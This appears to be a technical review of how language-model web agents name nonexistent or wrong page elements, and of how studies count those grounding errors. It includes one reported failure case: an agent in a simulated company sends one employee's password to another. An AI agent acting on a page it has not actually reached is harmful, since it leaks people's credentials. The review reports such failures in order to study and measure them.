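# Invented and wrong page elements in language-model web agents as inputs grow longer

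## How a web agent reads a page and names an element

A web agent is a language model that operates websites on someone's behalf. The model receives a description of the page open in a browser and replies with an action, such as clicking a button. It then receives a description of the resulting page, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done. Developers build these agents mostly for repetitive chores like filling out forms or ordering items. To click a button, the model has to name it, and sometimes it names an element that isn't on the page or names the wrong one.

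Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. The model received the page and a list of the actions available on it. It responded with an instruction to type into a search box, which was a reasonable guess for a car site, but the list had no search box. Clicking the "Shop" link in the page header would have opened the inventory.

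The evidence is mixed on whether the amount of text in a web page causes agents to name invented or wrong elements. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing a short page description with a long one increased the number of failed actions in a weaker model and reduced it in stronger ones. Interpreting that result requires knowing what the model reads and how it identifies page elements.

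### The loop

Researchers call the page description the observation. In the notation of Enomoto and colleagues, the model at step *t* chooses an action *a*ₜ on the basis of its instructions *I*, the current observation *o*ₜ, and the observations and actions of earlier steps:

*a*ₜ ~ π( *a*ₜ | *I*, *o*ₜ, (*o*₀, *a*₀), …, (*o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) )

The browser carries out the action, and the page moves from state *s*ₜ to state *s*ₜ₊₁. The model receives only an observation of the new state, *o*ₜ₊₁ = Ω(*s*ₜ₊₁), where Ω is the procedure that turns the live page into text or an image. The same page can therefore yield a short observation or a very long one, depending on Ω. Actions still run on the full page, including the parts that the observation left out.

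In practice, all of this goes into one prompt. For example, the template in *Region4Web* (2026) contains the task, the actions taken so far, the current page, and an instruction to give some reasoning and then exactly one action, such as `click('a324')`.

A failed action does not end the run. BrowserGym, research software that connects models to a browser, adds the browser's error message to the next observation, as Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) explain in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*. The test environment of *LoWAgent* (2026) does the same when an agent clicks a nonexistent element. An invented element therefore uses up one step, and the agent may recover on the next. But the number of steps is limited. Enomoto and colleagues allowed fifteen per task and treated anything longer as a failure.

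### One page, two descriptions

Websites deliver their pages as HTML markup, which the browser turns into a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model). Scripts can change the DOM while the page is open. The browser also maintains a smaller accessibility tree for screen readers and similar software. This tree lists the page's controls and text and omits most of the rest. The prompt in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) explains to the agent how to read one line of such a tree, in which `[40]` is the element's id, `link` is its kind, and `About` is its text.

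Take a small invented page on which an employee can order a laptop. In HTML it might look like this:

```
<div class="panel order-form" bid="a190">
  <h2 class="title" bid="a191">Standard laptop</h2>
  <label for="qty" class="lbl" bid="a192">Quantity</label>
  <input id="qty" type="text" value="1" class="fld w-sm" bid="a193">
  <div class="btn-row" style="z-index: 2" bid="a194">
    <button type="button" class="btn btn-grey" bid="a195">Add to cart</button>
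    <button type="submit" class="btn btn-blue" bid="a196">Order now</button>
  </div>
</div>
```

And as an accessibility tree:

```
[a191] heading 'Standard laptop'
[a193] textbox 'Quantity' value='1'
[a195] button 'Add to cart'
[a196] button 'Order now'
```

The `bid` values are element ids that BrowserGym generates, rather than ids from the website. BrowserGym injects them into both the DOM and the accessibility tree, so `a196` refers to the same button in both.

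These ids are also short-lived. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) had to renumber and match the elements before replaying recorded actions in a fresh browser session, because timestamps and loading order had changed the DOM. The web agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gets new references whenever the page state changes. A model therefore has to copy the id from the current observation each time, because it cannot rely on having learned that the order button is `a196`.

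Suppose the task is to order one standard laptop right away. The correct action is `click('a196')`. If the model writes `click('a198')`, the browser looks for an element with that id, finds none and returns a not-found error. If it writes `click('a195')`, the browser presses a different button, which adds the laptop to the cart without ordering it. This wrong-element error produces no error message, so the agent can notice it only by reading the next page and working out that no order went through.

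Grounding is the usual term for turning an intention ("press the order button") into an operation on a particular element. Both slips are grounding errors, but they can have different causes. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) distinguishes a false belief about the page, which it counts as hallucination, from a bad choice based on correct beliefs, which it counts as a planning error. In its example, an agent has to press "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and it clicks a button called `submit-btn`. The false belief is clear in that case. The cause is harder to identify on the laptop page, because the recorded click on `a195` would be the same whether the model mixed up two neighbouring buttons or assumed that orders go through the cart.

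### Why pages are long

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Markup uses tokens like any other text. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once.

Real pages have far more markup relative to content than the laptop form. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) shows a text field with the label "Total Weight (kg)" that takes more than 100 lines of HTML, most of it nested containers, style names and decoration. In the accessibility tree, the field takes two lines, one for the heading and one for the text box. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent and writes from experience running it, also describes the tree's drawbacks. Many sites have buttons without labels, which the tree cannot describe. Help text may appear far from the field it belongs to. If a dialog covers part of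 the page, the tree may not show which elements are underneath, so the agent may click on one of them. HTML can carry some of that layout information, such as the `z-index` in the invented page, which sets which elements lie on top.

The extreme page lengths in this literature come from business software. In *WorkArena*, Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024) measured pages that still held 40,000 to 500,000 tokens of HTML after they removed scripts, styles and empty elements. The models they tested had context windows of 8,000 tokens (Llama 3), 16,000 (GPT-3.5) and 128,000 (GPT-4o). They gave these models only accessibility trees and cut whatever did not fit from the end. An element beyond the cut was on the page but missing from the observation, so the model could reach it only by luck or by scrolling and clicking elsewhere first. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues warn that even an accessibility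 tree can exceed 100,000 tokens, and raw HTML 1,000,000.

Models with million-token context windows have since removed the hard limit for most pages, so Enomoto and colleagues could give models the HTML and the accessibility tree of the same pages and compare. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the input averaged 56,653 tokens per step with HTML, a little over eight times the 6,720 with the tree.

### WorkArena L1

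Several experiments on this question use the same set of tasks, called WorkArena. Drouin and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, built it on the company's platform, which large firms use for IT support, personnel matters and internal orders. WorkArena has 33 task types, each with many versions that use different names and values.

| Kind of task | Task types | Versions | What the agent has to do |
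|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 12 | 6,900 | Filter or sort a table of records |
| Forms | 5 | 5,000 | Create a record by filling in 1 to 26 fields |
| Service catalog | 9 | 3,550 | Order an item with given specifications |
| Dashboards | 4 | 1,862 | Read values off charts |
| Menus | 2 | 1,600 | Open an application, or log in as another user |
| Knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | Search articles to answer a question |

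A program checks the outcome, for instance by looking in the database for the order or the new record. The instructions are unambiguous, but the interface makes the tasks hard. It has fields that appear only after another field has a certain value, date pickers, menus that open on a right-click, and non-standard HTML. An example in *Action space*, a page of BrowserGym's documentation, begins a filtering task with `click('a46')`, `click('a2157')` and `fill('a2164', 'Asset tag')`. The high numbers in these ids suggest that such a page holds many elements. In 2024, none of the tested models completed any of the filtering tasks.

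The label "L1" came later, when *WorkArena++* (2024) combined the original tasks into longer ones. Enomoto and colleagues ran ten versions of each type, 330 tasks in all. All results on WorkArena L1 come from one company's pages, which are unusually heavy.

### Three ways to point at a target

An agent that uses element ids writes actions such as `click('a196')`. Ids are short, and the software can check them against the DOM before it executes the action. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) also injects numeric ids into the page, on the grounds that they are simpler than the path expressions programmers use to locate elements.

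An agent can instead describe the element in full. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues give the example of a forum's "Upvote" button, which an agent can click by id with `click("169")` or by description with a line of code that finds the form containing the text "17705" and takes the first button inside it. The CarMax agent also used descriptions: it had to reproduce an entry from its list, including the kind of action, a locating expression and the visible text. The model has to write much more this way, so it has more chances to write something that matches nothing. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, compared this format with one in which the model picks a numbered action from a list.

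An agent can use screen coordinates instead of naming an element. For the same "Upvote" button, the action is `mouse_click(x=121, y=197)`. Current agents may offer both methods. The agent in *NorthCUA Technical Report* can use an element reference or a point measured from the top left corner of the visible part of the page. Vardanyan describes a hybrid in which software draws numbered boxes over the clickable elements in a screenshot, the model outputs "click 5", and the software translates the number back into an element. On a calendar with hundreds of tiny cells, the labels overlap and make the screenshot unreadable.

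The way an agent names an element affects how easily its errors can be counted. An invented id fails at once with an error message, but a coordinate always hits some point on the screen, so a click on an imaginary button can pass without one. *WebRetriever* (2026) shows an agent that clicked on the words "NVIDIA Corp" to open a page of stock details, although that spot was not a control. A count of browser errors could easily miss that mistake. Error counts are therefore hard to compare between agents that point in different ways, and Enomoto and colleagues tested only ids.

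### What "longer" and "weaker" mean

In the formula for the loop, the input can grow through the description of the current page, *o*ₜ, as it does when HTML replaces the accessibility tree, or through the history. Enomoto and colleagues also ran agents that kept the accessibility trees of the previous nine steps, which raised the average input from 6,720 to 39,011 tokens. Nine old accessibility trees thus took fewer tokens than one page in HTML. The ids in a longer description of the current page are valid, but those in old pages may no longer be.

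Input can also grow through material that is irrelevant to the task. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* studies this kind of growth. Drouin and colleagues saw a mild version of it when longer explanations of the available actions lowered Llama 3's success rate on MiniWoB, a collection of toy web tasks, from 59.8% to 55.5%. They suspected that the extra text distracted the model. On WorkArena, extra text also pushed more of the page out of the small context windows. Length often changes along with other properties of the input. Switching to HTML, for example, adds both irrelevant markup and useful layout information, so a change in errors after the switch does not by itself show that length was responsible.

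Which models count as "weaker" depends on the year. In 2024 Drouin and colleagues called GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 the weaker models, and their strongest, GPT-4o, completed 42.7% of WorkArena tasks. In the 2026 experiment gpt-oss-20b was among the weaker models, and with accessibility trees it completed 46.4% of tasks of the same 33 types. The two set-ups differ in detail, but the later study's weak model did roughly as well as the earlier study's strongest. Scores have also risen quickly on office tasks outside the browser. On WorkBench, a test of workplace agents, the best result rose from 43% for GPT-4 in March 2024 to 98% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026).

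Studies also need a way to sort models into strong and weak, and most use a proxy. Enomoto and colleagues say they use proprietary models to represent the stronger group and open models to represent the weaker one. Even in their own data, this split matched performance only loosely. The proprietary o3-mini completed 39.7% of tasks with accessibility trees, fewer than the open gpt-oss-20b. By November 2026 the match was looser still. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer test of web agents, the open model Kimi 3.1 Pro completed 60.3% of tasks, against 62.3% for the best proprietary models, GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

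## How grounding errors are counted in action traces

An action trace records each observation the model received, each action it wrote and each response from the browser during one run. In a trace from the laptop page, a person could easily spot the clicks on `a198`, which does not exist, and `a195`, the wrong button. Counting such mistakes over thousands of actions requires a rule, and researchers have used four. They sort the browser's error messages, check the element named in the action against a list, compare the action with one that a person chose, or have a second language model judge it. These rules can give different totals for the same trace, so a finding that errors rose or fell with page length depends partly on the rule used.

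### Sorting the browser's error messages

Enomoto and colleagues executed their agents' actions through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from a program. When Playwright cannot carry out an action, it raises an exception, an error that comes with a short message. The team counted each exception as one grounding error and sorted the errors by phrases in the messages. They left out network failures and timeouts, where the action itself was well formed. Their scheme has ten categories:

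| Group | Category | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Scroll | The model gave `scroll()` an argument that the command does not accept |
| Format | Click | The same, for `click()` |
| Format | Select | The same, for `select_option()` |
| Element availability | Not found | No element in the DOM has the id |
| Element availability | Not visible | The page's styling hides the element |
| Element availability | Not enabled | The element is inactive, like a greyed-out button |
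| Element availability | Wrong type | The element does not support the action, as when a model tries to type into a heading |
| Element availability | Option not found | The menu exists but lacks the option that the model picked |
| Execution | Intercepted | Another element lies on top and receives the click |
| Execution | Invalid URL | The model gave `goto()` an address that does not work as one |

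The method needs few resources and no human labels, but its total includes errors that don't involve invented elements. A malformed scroll command has nothing to do with choosing an element, and an intercepted click may name the right button while a dialog covers it. The not-found category comes closest to a count of invented elements. Enomoto and colleagues interpret those errors as hallucinated ids, but they can have other causes. For example, if a script replaces an element after the model has read the page, an id that the model copied correctly will no longer work.

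The number of exceptions also depends on the software between the model and the browser. The agent in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* checks that an id exists in the DOM before it acts, and gives the model up to five retries if the id is missing. *WebOperator* (2025) describes a similar filter, which also checks for disabled buttons and read-only fields and executes only the actions it predicts will succeed. A model inside such a system could invent ids constantly without causing any browser exceptions. *WebChallenger* (2026) records only the attempt that eventually worked in the agent's history, so an error count based on that history would miss all the failed attempts.

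### Checking the element against a list

Aghzal and colleagues counted an action as hallucinated if it was missing from the list of available actions that their software had put in the prompt, so their count did not depend on the browser's response. In 300 runs of up to ten steps each on live websites, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% were hallucinated (about 675, or a little over two per run). Many of these actions named a control that would have suited the model's plan but did not exist, such as a search box on the CarMax site.

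If the software that builds the list misses a real button, the test wrongly counts an error when an agent uses that button. The test also counts a mistake in copying a long locating expression the same way as an invented search box.

An evaluator also has to decide what belongs on the list. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* asks evaluators to state the reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In its payment-form example, the DOM is the reference world and the model sees all of it. Agents that read accessibility trees see less. On the laptop page, the DOM contains `a194`, the box around the two buttons, but the tree omits it. If a model that has read only the tree writes `click('a194')`, the action passes a check against the DOM but fails a check against the observation. If the same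 model reads the HTML instead, the action passes both checks. An experiment that checks ids against the observation therefore changes its definition of an error when it switches from trees to HTML.

For agents that click on screen coordinates, the equivalent test is whether the point falls on a control. *OpAgent* (2026) uses such a test to compute training rewards. The system accepts any click that changes the page's address. Otherwise, it checks whether the point lies inside the rectangle of any interactive element in the accessibility tree. If the click misses every control and no pixel on the screen changes, the agent receives a small penalty. If the screen does change, a vision model judges whether the change was progress. The system would accept a click on the wrong link, because that also changes the address.

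### Comparing with a person's choice

Automatically detecting a click on the wrong button requires a record of the right one. Mind2Web, a collection of 2,000 web tasks, provides this record with saved pages and the actions people took on them. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) uses 490 actions from 90 of these tasks to test an agent called SeeAct. SeeAct first describes its next action in words, then matches the description to an HTML element. It does this separately for several sections of the page, then chooses among the resulting candidates.

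The researchers scored each of these stages against the human's action. With GPT-4o as the model, the description pointed to the annotated element in 70.2% of cases. After the matching stage, the element, the kind of action and any typed text all agreed with the annotation in 62.9% of cases, counting only the page section that contained the right answer. The figure was 54.3% after the agent had chosen among sections. Much of the loss came before the agent tried to match the description to an element, which a single accuracy score would not have shown. Grounding in the strict sense, the step from description to element, accounted for about seven points of the loss.

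The difficulty is that people can do most web tasks in more than one way, and Mind2Web records only one. Röder and colleagues read through the errors from a run of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 168 samples and sorted them by hand:

| Kind of "error" | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable action that differed from the recorded one | 39.2% |
| The right filters in a different order, or a different choice of filter | 11.4% |
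| Faulty reasoning about the task or page | 21.5% |
| Confusion between near-identical elements | 20.3% |
| A suspected mistake in the dataset | 7.6% |

So about half of these errors were acceptable actions, such as clicking a link for the Nike brand instead of the "Shoes" category when the task was to buy Nike shoes. Confusions between similar elements are the clearest wrong-element errors in the table and make up a fifth of the errors listed. Röder and colleagues attribute them to compressed HTML that gave the agent too little detail to tell the elements apart. When they accepted some alternative actions as correct, mostly steps a user can do in any order, scores rose by up to 8.3%.

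Scoring free text adds another source of error. If the agent describes a button in words, a program must match the description to an element. The classifier the team trained to do this was right 86.2% of the time on test pairs. In one set-up the agent named elements by letter, so the team could compare the classifier's scores with exact matching. All six models scored 2 to 8 percentage points higher with the classifier than with exact matching.

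Researchers also cannot tell from saved pages whether an agent would have noticed its mistake or repeated it, because the pages do not respond to its actions.

### Asking a second model to judge

An agent may also act on a false belief while using a perfectly valid element. To find such cases, someone has to compare the action with the agent's reasons and with what it had been shown. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, gave this job to another language model. They define a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to something in the agent's input, and they distinguish three kinds:

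- **Unfaithful to the task instructions:** the agent pursues a goal that the user did not set, or breaks a stated constraint.
- **Unfaithful to the interaction history:** it redoes a finished step or ignores the result of an earlier one.
- **Unfaithful to the observation:** it clicks a button that is not there, or assumes that it is on a page it never reached.

Under this definition, too, hallucinated actions are only a subset of wrong ones.

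Judging a whole trace is hard even for strong models. *AgentHallu* (2026) tested whether models could locate the step responsible for a hallucination. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of traces with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Zhang and colleagues avoided this search by testing models on single steps. They ran agents in web, office, coding and customer-service environments, looked for steps where the input contained a known trap but also enough information to avoid it, and saved the full input at those steps. Any model can then write the next action from the same input, so differences in earlier steps don't affect the comparison. The team also used o4-mini to create variants of some inputs by rewriting a small part of the observation.

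One of their traps is a request that the page cannot satisfy. In a task built on WorkArena, the agent had to sort a list of catalog items by a column called "Heavy shoulder", a random phrase that matches no column. One agent wrote `click('a265')` with a comment saying that it was assuming `a265` to be the id of that column. The judge, again o4-mini, reads the agent's reasoning, its action and the goal, and learns from the prompt that part of the goal is unachievable. It gives 2 points if the agent recognises and reports the problem, 1 if the agent hesitates or keeps looking, and 0 if it carries on as though the column existed. The hallucination rate is the share of saved inputs that earn a zero:

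HR = (1 / |C|) · Σ 𝟙[ *U*(*c*) = 0 ], summed over all *c* in *C*

Here *C* is the set of saved inputs, *U*(*c*) is the judge's score for input *c*, and 𝟙[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. An undecided agent therefore counts as not hallucinating.

The judge, o4-mini, also makes mistakes. It gave the same score as the human on 75.6% of 160 samples. Among the samples that people had scored as hallucinations, it agreed on 78.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 89.5%. In two reruns with some randomness in its output, o4-mini matched its own earlier scores in 84.9% and 81.9% of cases.

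| Model | All traps | Unachievable goals only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.416 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o | 0.339 | 0.593 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.290 | 0.457 |

These rates come from points chosen because agents tend to go wrong there, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary use. The first column also mixes web pages with software bugs and questions from simulated colleagues. The second is closer to the subject of invented elements, and there GPT-4o did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen model. Small gaps between models deserve little weight. In three more runs with random sampling, GPT-4o's overall rate averaged 0.302 with a standard deviation of 0.032, which puts it close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models are well behind those of late 2026. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues did not vary the length of the input, so their results show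 that hallucinated actions occur and what they look like, but not whether longer pages cause more of them.

### One trace, several totals

Suppose an agent has to order two standard laptops and reads accessibility trees. Its run, invented for illustration, takes ten actions:

| Step | Action | Result | Browser exception | Id in the tree? | Right target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `click('a52')` | Opens the hardware category | None | Yes | Yes |
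| 2 | `click('a120')` | Opens the laptop page | None | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | `fill('a193', '2')` | Sets the quantity | None | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | `click('a198')` | Nothing | Not found | No | No |
| 5 | `click('a198')` | Nothing | Not found | No | No |
| 6 | `click('a198')` | Nothing | Not found | No | No |
| 7 | `click('a198')` | Nothing | Not found | No | No |
| 8 | `click('a195')` | Adds the laptops to the cart | None | Yes | No |
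| 9 | `click('a196')` | An "Added to cart" message covers the button | Intercepted | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | `click('a196')` | The message has gone and the order goes through | None | Yes | Yes |

The run has five browser exceptions, or 0.5 per action. Counting repeats of the same failed action only once removes three of the not-found errors and leaves two errors in seven actions, or 0.29 per action. The list check finds four errors. A comparison with the right target also finds five errors, but it includes the click on "Add to cart" and leaves out the intercepted click. A check of the final result would count the run as a success because the order went through.

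Counting repeated errors can badly distort a comparison between models. For example, one model might invent an id in only 10 of 330 runs, always at the fourth step, and then repeat the click until it reaches a limit of fifteen steps. Each invention would count as twelve errors, for a total of 120. Another model might invent an id in 100 runs and recover every time, for a total of 100. The first model looks worse by raw count, although it invented a tenth as many ids. Dividing by the number of actions does not solve the problem, because repeated clicks still make up most of the first model's errors.

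Zhang and colleagues show an agent that got stuck in this way while looking for an order dated April 19, 2023. It kept clicking an element called `1492`, although no element had that id, and its stated reason alternated between going to page 1 and page 2 of the order history. The team saved the inputs from such runs after three or six identical actions to test whether a model would try something else. Across all the saved inputs with repetitive histories, GPT-4o repeated the action in 34.5% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 32.5%.

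Enomoto and colleagues report grounding errors as totals for each model and page description, not as rates. An agent that struggles may use more of its fifteen steps and so raise more exceptions, even if each action is no more likely to fail. Enomoto and colleagues also define a repetition rate, the share of actions identical to the one before. Reporting it alongside the error totals would help separate loops from new mistakes, although a repeat can be sensible, as in step 10 of the invented run.

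Systems also define an action differently. In *LoWAgent*, an agent fills in and submits an entire form in one action. An agent on WorkArena might need a dozen actions for a form of the same length, so one error raises the per-action error rate much more for *LoWAgent*. The rate also depends on how retries are counted. If a model proposes two nonexistent ids and then a valid one within a single step, the step has no failures when only the final outcome is counted, but two failures in three when every attempt is counted.

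### Invented ids that happen to exist

When a model makes up an id and some element happens to have it, the browser carries out the action and raises no exception. This is an inference from how the method works, and none of these studies estimates how often it happens.

Suppose a model invents ids at random from a range of plausible ones, and a fraction *p* of that range exists on the page. About *p* of its inventions will then go uncounted, and *N* inventions will leave about (1 − *p*)*N* not-found errors. The DOM of the laptop page contains `a190` to `a196`. If a model that has read the accessibility tree guesses evenly among `a190` to `a199`, *p* is 0.7:

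| Guessed id | What it is | Which methods count an error |
|---|---|---|
| `a197`, `a198`, `a199` | Nothing | Exceptions, list check, target comparison |
| `a190`, `a192`, `a194` | Elements in the DOM that the tree leaves out | List check, target comparison |
| `a191`, `a193`, `a195` | Elements in the tree, but wrong ones | Target comparison |
| `a196` | The order button, by luck | None |

The exception count identifies three of the ten guesses, the list check six, and the target comparison nine. If the model had read the HTML, its input would have included all seven existing ids, and the list check would have identified only three guesses, even though the model guessed in the same way.

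The ids that agents invent are probably not random. Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that wrote `click('339')` when the button's id was `a339`. They suspect that the other ids on the page misled it, since most were plain numbers. They left cases like this out of their benchmark because the trigger was ambiguous and other models handled it without trouble. Such a near miss raises an exception only if the page has no element called `339`, and a page full of numeric ids could easily have one. Similarly, the guess of `a265` for the "Heavy shoulder" column is the same mistake whether or not that id exists on the page, but it produces a not-found error only if the id is missing.

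Repeats push the count in the other direction. If a model repeats a failed click with probability *r* each time, one invention that does raise an exception produces 1 / (1 − *r*) errors on average, ignoring the step limit. Putting the two together gives a rough formula:

recorded not-found errors ≈ *N* · (1 − *p*) / (1 − *r*)

If *p* and *r* stay the same when researchers change the page description, the ratio between the two error counts is still a fair estimate of the ratio of inventions. But recorded errors would also double, with no new inventions, if *p* fell from 0.7 to 0.4 or *r* rose from 0.5 to 0.75. A longer description could plausibly change either one. It contains many more real ids, and a model that mixes those up will name elements that exist, which raises *p* and leaves more of its mistakes uncounted. A count of not-found errors would then understate the harm done by long pages.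 If the longer input instead makes the model more likely to get stuck, the count would overstate how many ids it invents.

### Errors that stop and errors that go through

An action on a nonexistent element is a fairly safe failure because it leaves the page unchanged, whereas an action on the wrong existing element changes something, and the agent continues from there. In another impossible WorkArena task from *MIRAGE-Bench*, the agent had to sort incidents by a column called "Company eye". It chose `click('a529')`, where `a529` is the id of a real column named "Company", and planned to add that column to the list. The browser's response would not have shown that the user had asked for something else.

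Silent errors can also build on one another across steps. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of the main differences between hallucinations in agents and in models that only write text.

The most serious example in *MIRAGE-Bench* comes from a simulated software company whose employees are language models. An agent had to tell several employees that their passwords were invalid. After writing to Mike Chen, it needed to click element `57` and then enter Mark Johnson's name to open a chat with him. It merged the two steps into one malformed click command, so the chat with Mike stayed open. Although the next observation clearly showed this, the agent acted as if it had switched chats and sent Mark's password to Mike. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent may then mistake one employee's new password for the other's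 and set it for both accounts.

They built further test inputs around this kind of failure by showing models the old page again after an action that should have changed it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hallucinated on 55.1% of these inputs, GPT-4o on 38.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 20.5%. In the original case, a count of browser exceptions would have included at most the malformed click. It would have treated the message containing the password as a successful action, because the message went into a real text box in an open chat.

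## Failure reports of invented elements on short pages and in screenshots

Researchers also read failed runs one at a time, and such readings show that agents invent elements even on very short pages.

### A page with five elements

Hu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBCOT*, trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to operate websites from accessibility trees. One task was to use Wolfram Alpha, a calculation site, to find the energy a man uses climbing 2,500 steps. The tree had five entries: the page itself, an "Upgrade to Pro" button, an "Apps" button, a "Tour" link and a "Sign in" button. The model reasoned that its query was already in the input field and that it should now press the "Compute input button", number 11. It then wrote `click [11]`, although the highest id on the page was 5.

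This failure can therefore happen without a long page. But the prompt also included the agent's instructions, its earlier thoughts and actions, and the most recent earlier pages. "Compute input button" is an oddly specific name to make up, so the model may have copied it and its id from one of those pages. If so, the button may still have been on the live page but missing from the tree. Hu and colleagues print only the current tree, which is consistent with either invention or copying.

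Training probably played a part too. Hu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the reasoning in their training data as forward-looking plans. For their main model they rewrote only the runs in which the agent had looped, but the model in this example was a test variant for which they rewrote every run. The variant completed 19.2% of tasks on a set of live websites, compared with 31.8% for the main model, and its runs frequently contained hallucinations. Both models read the same kind of tree, so page length probably doesn't explain the gap. However, Hu and colleagues did not count the hallucinations in either model's runs.

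### Labels that were not in the picture

Screenshots can also give a model a page in few tokens. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, introduced SeeAct, the agent that Röder and colleagues later analyzed stage by stage. It ran on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. In one version, software drew numbered boxes on the screenshot, and GPT-4V had to match its description of the next action to one of the numbers.

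The software drew boxes only around elements that a smaller model had ranked as likely candidates, so the right element sometimes had no box. GPT-4V's prompt included an instruction to answer "NA" in that case and not to make up a number.

Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 steps at which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong target. In 54% of them, the target had no box or label, and GPT-4V misread or made up image content and gave a number anyway. In the other 46%, the target had a box, but GPT-4V gave the wrong number, often that of a neighbouring element.

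These inputs used few tokens but contained a lot of content. One screenshot takes 1,445 tokens as an image, while the 423 corresponding HTML elements take 186,490 tokens as text. The test pages averaged 500 to 600 elements. The failures show that GPT-4V could invent a label without reading a long text, but they don't show whether it would have done so on a nearly empty screen.

The 54% is also a share of failures, not a failure rate. If GPT-4V invented a number at 54 steps with an unlabelled target, its failure rate on such steps would be 90% if it had met 60 of them, but 10% if it had met 540. The sample contains no successes, so the rate cannot be calculated from it. Nor can the sample show an effect of length, because that would require knowing how long the pages were when GPT-4V answered correctly.

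### What WebVoyager counted as hallucination

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, also gave GPT-4V screenshots with numbered boxes, together with the text of the elements. They sampled 300 tasks and assigned each failure a main reason by hand:

| Main reason | Share of failures | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation stuck | 44.4% | Running out of steps, for instance through useless scrolling |
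| Visual grounding | 24.8% | Misread characters, unnoticed changes, clicks on a neighbouring element |
| Hallucination | 21.8% | Incomplete answers, and actions that work but are wrong |
| Prompt misalignment | 9.0% | Replies without a usable action, and stopping early |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 133 failures, 29 of them hallucinations. He and colleagues describe the hallucinations mostly as wrong answers that look right. In one case the agent had to report the number of quizzes in an online course and gave the number for the first module only. The category also includes typing into the wrong text box, which is a wrong-element error. They mention no nonexistent elements here, so the 29 should not be counted as invented elements.

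The visual grounding failures are closer to this report's subject. The agent sometimes mistook the numbers on a calendar for the labels that the software had drawn. A "22" on such a page can be a date or the label of another element. In another failure, the agent had to find a flight for January 22, selected December 22, and tried and failed to correct the date.

He and colleagues also compared the 15 websites they tested. Success tended to be lower on sites with more interactive elements per page and longer runs. This is weak evidence about crowding, because the sites also differ in what the tasks require. Booking and flight sites, for example, have calendars. On Google Flights, the agent completed 59.5% of tasks with screenshots but only 7.1% with accessibility trees. He and colleagues blame the trees' complexity and length, but a screenshot also shows a calendar's layout in a way that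 a list of elements does not.

### Clicks that always land somewhere

An agent that clicks by coordinates cannot cause a not-found error, because every point on a screen is a valid target. If the model invents a "Compute" button and tries to click it, the trace shows a misclick on blank space, text or another control, just as it would if the model had missed a real button.

Telling an invented element from a missed click requires seeing the model's reasoning. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) uses "grounding error" only for cases in which the model identifies the correct visible target in its reasoning but its click misses, so an imagined button doesn't count as one. In *HalluClear*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) put such cases in their own category, "element existence", separate from mistakes about an element's properties or its position relative to others. The most common perception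 errors they found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images, were about relative position rather than existence.

Even with written reasoning, these judgements are uncertain. Jin and colleagues had several models judge the same outputs from the agent GUI-Owl-7B. Gemini 3 found hallucinations in 54.5% of them and Seed-1.8 in 39.0%. Both figures, like the *MIRAGE-Bench* rates, come from inputs chosen because agents tend to fail on them.

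*WebRetriever* also uses the word "hallucination" for more than invented targets. Besides the click on "NVIDIA Corp", it applies the word to an agent that unnecessarily clicked on a basketball score to find out the result. The score was real and already visible on the screen.

A model can misclick even when it understands what an element does. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tests whether models can locate elements and predict the results of actions on them, using screenshots from several operating systems. GPT-5 placed its point inside the right element in only 3.8% of cases, but it correctly answered 66.5% of multiple-choice questions about what would happen after an action on a given element.

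### Whether accuracy falls on crowded screens

Many failure reports attribute errors to crowded screens. *UI-Vision* (2025) shows a model missing a small "Calligraphy" item in a dense desktop program. *GUI-G²* (2025) lists online maps and complex software among the main places where its model has trouble. In *V2P* (2025), the model's attention (the weight it gives each part of the image) scatters across cluttered screens. *SEE* (2026) describes a phone screen with several "Food" icons. The model tapped one that matched the description but was not the one in the answer key, so the tap counted as an error.

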